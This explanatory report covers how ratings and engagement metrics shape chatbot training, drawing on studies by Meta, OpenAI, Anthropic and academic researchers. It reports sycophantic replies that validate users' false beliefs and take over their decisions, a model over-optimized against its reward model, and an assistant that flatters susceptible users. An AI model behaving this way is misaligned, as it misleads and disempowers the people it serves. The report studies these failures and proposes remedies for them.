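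### The failure of version 12

The failure of one version also made the engineers more cautious. Before a release, they had reward models compare the new version's replies with the previous version's on the same prompts. Successful versions typically won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from real users, which looked like a large improvement, but it won only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing.

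Meta then gave the new version to a random group of users for seven days. It measured engagement by breadth (how regularly people used the product during the test) and depth (how much they used it, counting only those who used it at all). Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%.

Depth can fall harmlessly when a version attracts many occasional users, who lower the average. That is unlikely here, since breadth barely changed. The engineers concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, a pattern known as extremal Goodhart. They also noticed a surge in emojis, but it had begun in version 11, which succeeded, so emojis alone don't explain the failure.

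Since then, the engineers have treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign and aimed for about 60%. They also watch for large gaps between results on user prompts and on internal prompts. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. But the exact limit is only a rule of thumb, because just one of the eight public versions failed.

Version 12's main reward was learned from paid annotators' choices, and *CharacterFlywheel* does not state that this version trained on users' clicks. The version's failure is therefore not direct evidence against thumbs ratings, but it suggests that a reward learned from paid annotators can also fail when a model is optimized too hard for it.

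The annotators' choices were hard to predict as well. When a reward model trained on older comparisons was tested on a new batch from live chats, it picked the reply that annotators preferred only 50% to 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. After training on the new batch, it was right 61% to 67% of the time. A developer who uses annotators' choices instead of clicks therefore has to keep collecting new comparisons.

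Some unwanted habits don't come from the reward. In one test, Meta's engineers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The engineers think the model imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Meta judged all these versions by engagement. The main quality measures in *CharacterFlywheel* include preachy replies, needless refusals and positive sentiment (which rose from about 45% to 60% of replies), but none covers sycophancy or users' welfare. If version 12 had kept people chatting longer by making them dependent, it would have counted as a success in Meta's test. The drop in depth could even have been good for some users, since heavier use does not necessarily bring greater benefit.

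### Harm and approval in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's 2026 study *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, examines the text of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of harm. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

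The grades covered three risks. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is spying on them. It might also take over their value judgements, for example by declaring a partner "toxic", or their actions, for example by writing every message to a romantic interest for the user to copy. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they can seldom tell from a transcript what the user really values or what happened afterwards.

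Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But a moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by sycophantically validating what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. These beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. A reply that confirmed the woman's suspicions about her sister's motives would fit this description.

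Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations in a second sample of more than 500,000 interactions that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They graded these interactions in the same way. For each of the three risks, interactions graded moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it can't arise merely because people rate relationship advice more favorably than help with code.

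This is an association, and it has other possible explanations. Someone who already trusts Claude may both hand over more decisions and rate it more generously. Selection bias could also affect the comparison, and the researchers couldn't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. The grading was also imprecise: Claude's grades were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but a one-level difference can turn "mild" into "moderate", the cut-off for this analysis.

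Sharma and colleagues mention that the higher ratings could also reflect a robust human desire to defer. Handing over a decision isn't harmful in itself. A tired person who lets Claude word an awkward email may have lost nothing, in which case the high rating is deserved.

In some conversations, users revealed that they had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Approval was again above average where Claude had helped establish a false belief, and in the December sample most of these users still held the belief. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Many of these users expressed regret. Some, for instance, wrote "it wasn't me" after sending messages that Claude had drafted.

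The contrast fits the experiments with hindsight ratings, in which people marked down bad advice only after learning how it had turned out. But the method partly explains the contrast. The researchers looked for regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, and a person who has just blamed Claude for a mistake is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The low ratings therefore don't show that thumbs ratings are a sign of harm in general. The group would have left out anyone who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation to say so.

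The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also grew over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The data can't establish that training on ratings made Claude worse. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started to rate it. Improvements in Claude could also have contributed. If it fails less often at basic tasks, fewer people click thumbs-down over such failures, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

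### Testing a standard preference model

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model of the kind used to train assistants, because user approval would matter most if it carried over into training. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, not just to predict thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to settle a moral question. They kept the 360 that were most likely to produce such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model judged which replies were disempowering. The researchers then used the preference model to choose the best reply from samples of increasing size, up to all 32.

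The standard preference model was close to neutral toward disempowering replies. Having it choose from more replies changed the share of disempowering ones little. A model that ignores a feature chooses replies with that feature as often as random selection would, however many replies there are. For comparison, the study included one artificial model that always chose a disempowering reply if there was one, and another that chose one only when every reply was disempowering.

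These neutral scores are partly reassuring, because a model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have favoured sycophantic replies. But they also mean that a standard preference model can't be relied on to remove such replies. If an assistant is already sycophantic after earlier training, as the open models studied by Yang and colleagues were, neutral scores will leave it that way.

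A flat average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models. The judge sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and this noise would make any real preference look weaker. The prompts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often the preference model would favour disempowering replies in ordinary use.

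### What an incident, an experiment and an observation can show

| Evidence | What differed | What the company measured | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's April 2025 update | Several training changes at once | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and use, then behaviour after launch | Any of the other changes, or their combination |
| Meta's training on hearts | Only the weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from live users | Few, for the rise in hearts |
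| Meta's version 12 | One whole version from the next | Engagement over seven days | Any difference between the versions |
| Anthropic's rated conversations | Whether Claude's grader saw a risk | Share of ratings that were positive | Differences between users and their problems |

Only Meta's experiment isolates the effect of using ratings in training. Its random assignment makes it convincing evidence that such training raises the rate of hearts. The trained versions also scored lower on helpfulness, which suggests that the extra hearts did not simply reflect a better assistant. OpenAI's account describes a more serious failure but leaves its cause less certain. Anthropic's study covers the most personal conversations and comes closest to measuring harm, but it did not assign the risky replies at random.

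The companies also chose what to publish. OpenAI had reason to present the update as a correctable mistake, and an explanation based on users' tastes makes users partly responsible. But it also volunteered that it had overruled its own testers, which outsiders could not have known. Han and colleagues removed the numbers from the graph behind their correlation of 0.95. *CharacterFlywheel* gives exact formulas for breadth and depth but doesn't specify which actions count as engagement. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own users, but outsiders can't check the original conversations.

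Three competitors reported problems that made their own products look worse, which gives their reports some weight. Their findings are not fully independent, though. Meta's engineers cite OpenAI's account when they describe ending bias, and may have recognised sycophancy in their data partly because they had read about it.

All three companies also relied on what users did inside the product. If the woman had quarrelled with her sister while using one of these assistants, her thumbs-up could have entered the training data, and her next visit would have counted as engagement. Anthropic's method examines each conversation separately, so it could have detected her regret only if she had written about it in the same chat.

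## Ways to correct, delay or supplement immediate ratings

A company can respond to these problems by changing how it collects feedback, correcting the feedback afterwards, or giving it less influence over training. If it ignored the feedback, it would miss failures that are hard to find any other way.

### Evidence that user feedback is worth keeping

Users often comment on an answer in their next message, for example by asking for a missing label on a chart. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such comments in two public collections of conversations, one from Chatbot Arena and the other, WildChat, from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to GPT models. In 109 conversations labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was critical. The rare praise was sometimes misleading, because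 some users praised a model for complying with harmful requests.

To test whether complaints help in training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or after reading the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 conversations at a time. GPT-4 then graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users.

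| Source of complaints | Model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved MT-Bench scores in three of the four comparisons but lowered WildBench scores in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow these requests less closely. They also tried simply encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones. The results were mixed, with Vicuna's WildBench score falling from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the data.

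Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that AI graders are to blame for such disappointing results. They took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model insert an error into each in four different ways. In one example, a command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment explaining the fix. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chats.

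The last column of the table covers only cases where the model fixed the problem with feedback but not without it. It shows the share of these cases in which an AI judge comparing the two answers preferred the one that fixed the problem.

| Test | Improving model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
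| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results for inserted errors are convincing because the researchers knew the right fix, although the simulated user had also told the model that fix. The results for real complaints are less convincing. The grader checked whether the new answer did what the complaint asked, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Its verdicts also agreed poorly with a human's, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for inserted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

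Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on the feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports training models on feedback from 14,000 WildChat conversations. The method shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each word in the original answer. Training then makes words more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell. All five of Qwen3-8B's benchmark scores improved, including instruction-following (from 83.9 to 85.0) and general knowledge (from 62.5 to 63.3). The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on one general benchmark but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts.

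Feedback in conversation therefore helps find defects that users notice. But none of these benchmarks tested personal advice, and the woman who quarrelled with her sister had no complaint when she read the soothing reply.

### A neutral asker and hidden labels

If someone with no stake in the product asks for the rating, users have less reason to be polite or to guess what the company hopes to hear. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In Bangalore, almost nobody preferred the bad video clip when the interviewer claimed neither clip as her own. But therapy clients gave similar scores whether or not their therapist would see the scores.

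Economists have studied a similar question by varying whether experimenters could identify the people deciding how much money to give away. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) compared four such studies and one that varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average, but anonymity can make people less generous for reasons unrelated to pleasing a researcher.

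Hiring an outside survey firm costs money and requires sharing users' contact details, and perhaps some of their conversations. The expense is easiest to justify for interviews and for studies run by a chatbot's own developers. An outside firm would probably make little difference to a thumbs-up that a user clicks alone at home.

Hiding which version is new, or who made it, prevents the kind of bias that the label "new" caused even when the products were identical. This takes almost no effort in an A/B test, provided the company doesn't announce the new version during the test.

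People who receive help know it, so researchers can't hide it from them. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023), a study in Afghanistan, discusses how recipients might understate their well-being to obtain more aid, or overstate it so that policymakers would expand the programme. Researchers therefore can't assume that the bias makes the help look more effective than it was.

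### Bounding demand effects by inducing them

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth propose measuring how much people respond to a deliberate hint, then using that response to set bounds on how much an unintended hint could have mattered. In one of their experiments, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Some earned one cent per 100 points and others earned nothing extra. The researchers told some people in each group that they would "do us a favor" by working more than they normally would, and told others that they would do so by working less.

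| Average score, rounded | Asked to work less | No hint | Asked to work more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,020 | 1,360 | 1,620 |
| Bonus | 1,800 | 1,900 | 1,970 |

Without hints, the bonus raised the score by about 540 points. The smallest effect consistent with the hints is the bonus group's score when asked to work less minus the other group's score when asked to work more, or 1,800 − 1,620 = 180 points. The largest comes from the opposite pairing, 1,970 − 1,020 = 950 points. So the bonus would still have increased effort even if people had been trying hard to please the researchers. With a milder hint, which only stated what the researchers expected, the range narrowed to 530–588 points.

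A company could apply the same method to ratings. Suppose users rate an old version 5.0 and a new one 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Hints toward lower or higher ratings move the old version's average between 4.9 and 5.1 and the new one's between 5.2 and 5.5. The new version's lead is between 5.2 − 5.1 = 0.1 and 5.5 − 4.9 = 0.6, so demand characteristics can't explain all of it. If the ranges were instead 4.6 to 5.4 and 4.8 to 5.8, the lead could be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.2, and the company couldn't tell which version users really preferred.

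The method assumes that people don't defy the hints. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by giving the same people a task without a hint and then with one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% did the opposite. The method also assumes that the deliberate hint is at least as strong as any hint already present in the study. That is plausible for an online survey but doubtful for face-to-face interviews. Across 11 tasks, the stronger hints in opposite directions produced behaviour about 0.6 standard deviations apart. The foreign interviewer's effect on drivers in Bangalore was larger, at about 1.5 standard deviations if opinions are normally distributed.

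The main drawback is the need for extra participants. Repeating one question with a hint at the end of the study requires fewer participants and gave similar results.

The bounds matter most when two versions are almost equally good. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes an attempt to create false results by giving two groups opposite hints. The hints never eliminated or reversed a real effect, but in larger online samples they sometimes produced an apparent effect where none existed.

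### Random samples and weighting

A company can address selection bias by inviting a random sample of users to answer a question, whereas hiding labels doesn't change who decides to rate. If everyone invited answers, a sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate a percentage to within about 3 points.

Many people will ignore the invitation, however. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 answer, and 320 of them are satisfied. The satisfied share of all 1,000 could be anything from 32%, if everyone who didn't answer was dissatisfied, to 92%, if they were all satisfied. A random invitation still has an advantage over a thumbs-up button, because the company knows who didn't answer and can contact some of them again. But the invitation interrupts people who came for something else.

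Companies can also reweight the ratings they already have. Suppose an assistant has 9,000 chats about recipes and 1,000 about relationships. Users rate 90 of the recipe chats, and 81 of those ratings are positive. They rate 100 of the relationship chats, and 50 of those ratings are positive. The simple average is 131 out of 190, or 69% positive. Weighting each topic by its share of all chats gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

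Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, automate this by grouping conversations with similar meaning. They cite one company's assistant whose ratings were 34% positive but whose corrected quality estimate was 83%. Selection made the assistant look worse than it was because dissatisfied users were more likely to leave ratings. The 83% is an estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm that the correction is accurate.

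Weighting by topic is accurate only if, within each topic, people who rate had the same experience as people who don't. Otherwise the company also needs to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. The 30 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down in 1,000 chats from the earlier example could equally have come from an assistant that helped 600 users, if 5% of them and 1% of the others clicked, or from one that helped 800, if the click rates were 3.75% and 2%.

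Morandi and Viswanathan simulated ratings with varying amounts of selection bias, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The simple average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when they gave it approximate information about click rates, but without that information the error was still 22 to 33 points. They suggest obtaining the information from the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but those numbers also depend on the assistant's quality, so a random survey would be a safer source.

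### More specific questions

A general question such as "How satisfied are you?" lets a pleasant tone influence the answer. Asking how helpful the assistant was can reduce that influence, but it did so in only one of the two longer trials of this question.

It is better to ask users about things they can observe. Answering "Did the code run?" takes less guesswork than answering "Was this good code?" If a user seeks help after a quarrel with her sister, the assistant could ask whether she now knows what to say to her, or ask later whether they have spoken.

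Specific answers are also more useful for fixing problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared comments with different amounts of detail. Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of the inserted errors without a comment and 59.5% with a comment that, much like a thumbs-down, indicated only that something was wrong. It fixed 65.9% when the comment identified the problem and 80.8% when the comment also explained the solution.

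Longer surveys take more of the user's time and will probably get fewer answers, which makes selection bias worse. People may also answer every question based on one overall impression, as many parolees did when they rated their counsellors.

### Asking again days later

Asking users for feedback later addresses the gap between immediate relief and lasting outcome. The best evidence for this comes from the RLHS shopping experiment, in which people could tell the good adviser from the bad one only after learning how their purchases had turned out.

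Anderson and colleagues propose following up with consenting users days or weeks after the conversation. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate models and would train on them only after checking that they were valid. The questions could come from established scales, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but should also cover the user's particular decision, which general scales can miss.

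Asking users twice introduces another bias. People's first answers on a questionnaire can be higher than later ones even when their feelings haven't changed, a pattern called initial elevation. *No initial elevation on personality self reports paper* tested whether changing feelings explained the pattern and found no sign that they did. A fall in reported distress between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that a chat helped. Comparing randomly assigned versions of the assistant solves this problem because both groups answer the same number of times. Users also don't have to judge whether the assistant helped, a kind of judgment the men from Cambridge and Somerville could not make.

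### Measuring behaviour

Researchers can avoid some reporting biases by recording what people do, as they did with the parolees' arrests. For an assistant, researchers might record whether a user submitted the job application they asked about or had to ask for the same repair again.

However, users can change their behaviour on purpose. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people using a music recommender adapted their likes and the time they spent on songs to influence its later recommendations. Someone who knows that an assistant learns from ratings might likewise give a thumbs-up to get more answers like that one, not because the answer helped.

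A company sees mainly what people do inside its own product, and return visits are weak evidence that the product helped them. To see what they do elsewhere, the company would need access to their messages, calendars or purchases, which would be a major intrusion on their privacy for the sake of a better evaluation.

### Ratings for ranking and alarms

Companies can limit the damage from biased ratings by training on them less directly. Meta, for example, used predicted reactions to help choose among replies that its models had already written. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are flattering and those replies always get the highest predicted ratings. Choosing the top-rated of four replies raises the flattering share to at most 4% in one round. But in the idealised RLHF formula, even a 60-to-40 preference for flattery among raters raises the share to 37% at β = 10.

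This protection weakens if the company retrains on the chosen replies and repeats the process many times. When the ratings are right, it also slows the spread of good but rare replies.

Ratings can also be used to detect problems, as therapists use symptom scores. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest flagging any topic where estimated quality is below 70% and the estimate is precise, with priority for common topics. The threshold is only an example, and they have not used real traffic to test their alarms for changes over time.

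Monitoring for low ratings misses advice that users like at first and later regret. An alarm for sycophancy would also have to flag suspicious increases in ratings, such as a sudden rise in approval of relationship advice. People would then need to read a sample of the conversations, which takes time and raises privacy concerns.

### Separate tests for sycophancy

A separate test can detect sycophancy even if every user enjoys it. OpenAI had no such test when it launched its sycophantic update. Testers can, for example, describe a quarrel between two sisters to the assistant twice, once from each sister's point of view. If the assistant blames the other sister each time, testers can conclude, without knowing who was right, that it is siding with whoever is asking.

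Anderson and colleagues want such tests to distinguish sympathy from agreement, so that an assistant doesn't lose points for kindness. They also recommend testing long conversations, in which a mistaken belief can gradually grow stronger, and repeating the same scenarios after every major update. Companies should compare results between groups of users, because an assistant may challenge some people and flatter others. The assistant in the simulated therapy experiment singled out susceptible users in a similar way.

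Using an AI grader makes these tests cheaper but less reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash recognised the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed a user's feedback. A grader that tends to miss the same errors as the assistant may therefore approve its bad advice. Developers can also overcorrect. An assistant that disagrees with everyone would pass a crude sycophancy test, and users have complained about assistants that became cold as well as ones that flattered them.

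### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues combine several of these remedies. They propose that AI companies offer at least one widely available mode designed and tested for users' long-term well-being. Immediate preference would remain the standard for tasks such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, users could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes.

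For example, a person might keep asking an assistant for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once, but hearing it for weeks can delay the person in looking honestly at the situation. The assistant could point out the pattern and ask whether the person wants a different kind of help.

The paper describes three training signals for this mode, listed here from least to most resources required. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The second is a model's prediction of the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by how much users later regret them or how clearly those users see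 their situation.

Critics could call such a mode paternalistic. The company would have to decide what counts as well-being, and persistently challenging users could become coercive. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and could leave it. They want companies to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to have defaults and labels audited.

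Letting users choose a coach is a good answer to the charge of coercion, because a person who asks for one has agreed to some discomfort. Training every assistant on immediate approval also imposes a standard that users didn't choose. The option is a weaker answer to the question of who defines well-being, because agreeing to a coach doesn't mean agreeing with every value used to train it. Users' freedom to leave also limits the benefit. A user who is angry with her sister may switch to a more agreeable mode just when a challenge would be most useful, and people who most want validation may never choose the coach.

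Some might argue that companies could add these features through instructions and interface design without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues respond that a model trained for approval would keep working against such instructions. Their paper doesn't test the proposed mode, so neither side has direct evidence from it. A fair trial would randomly assign the mode among volunteers, because people who volunteer for it probably differ from those who don't.

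### Obstacles to long-term measurement

Follow-ups create a privacy problem because the company must keep a record of who discussed what. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage surveillance, and want the data to be minimal and voluntary. To compare versions, a company could record only which version each person used and ask everyone the same questions. Without the conversations, it would learn less about why one version did better.

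Drop-out can make equally good versions appear different. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 users do well with either version, and 20% of users answer the follow-up, except that those who do badly with the new version are half as likely to answer. For every 1,000 users of the new version, the company hears from 120 who did well and 40 who did badly. The new version's success rate then appears to be 75%, compared with 60% for the old one. Paying people to answer can reduce this problem, as can contacting them outside the product, since users who have abandoned the assistant won't see a question inside it.

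Even complete follow-up responses from users don't identify which of the assistant's replies affected the outcome. A person may exchange hundreds of messages with an assistant in a month, while friends, work and luck also affect how things turn out. Random assignment can show that one version of the assistant led to better results on average, but not which replies training should reinforce, whereas a thumbs-up at least refers to a particular reply.

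Detecting small effects also requires many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of users whose quarrels end well, a company needs about 1,500 answers per version. Detecting a rise to 61% takes about 37,000. If one user in ten responds, the company must invite about 370,000 people per version, which is feasible for a large company but not for most university researchers.

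Waiting a month for results delays each release, and the results may favour a version that people use less, which would reduce revenue for a company paid by usage. A model that predicts long-term outcomes from early signs would make results available sooner. But it would be another reward model, and an assistant trained against it could learn to produce the early signs without the outcomes. The company would have to keep surveying users to check that the predictions still held.
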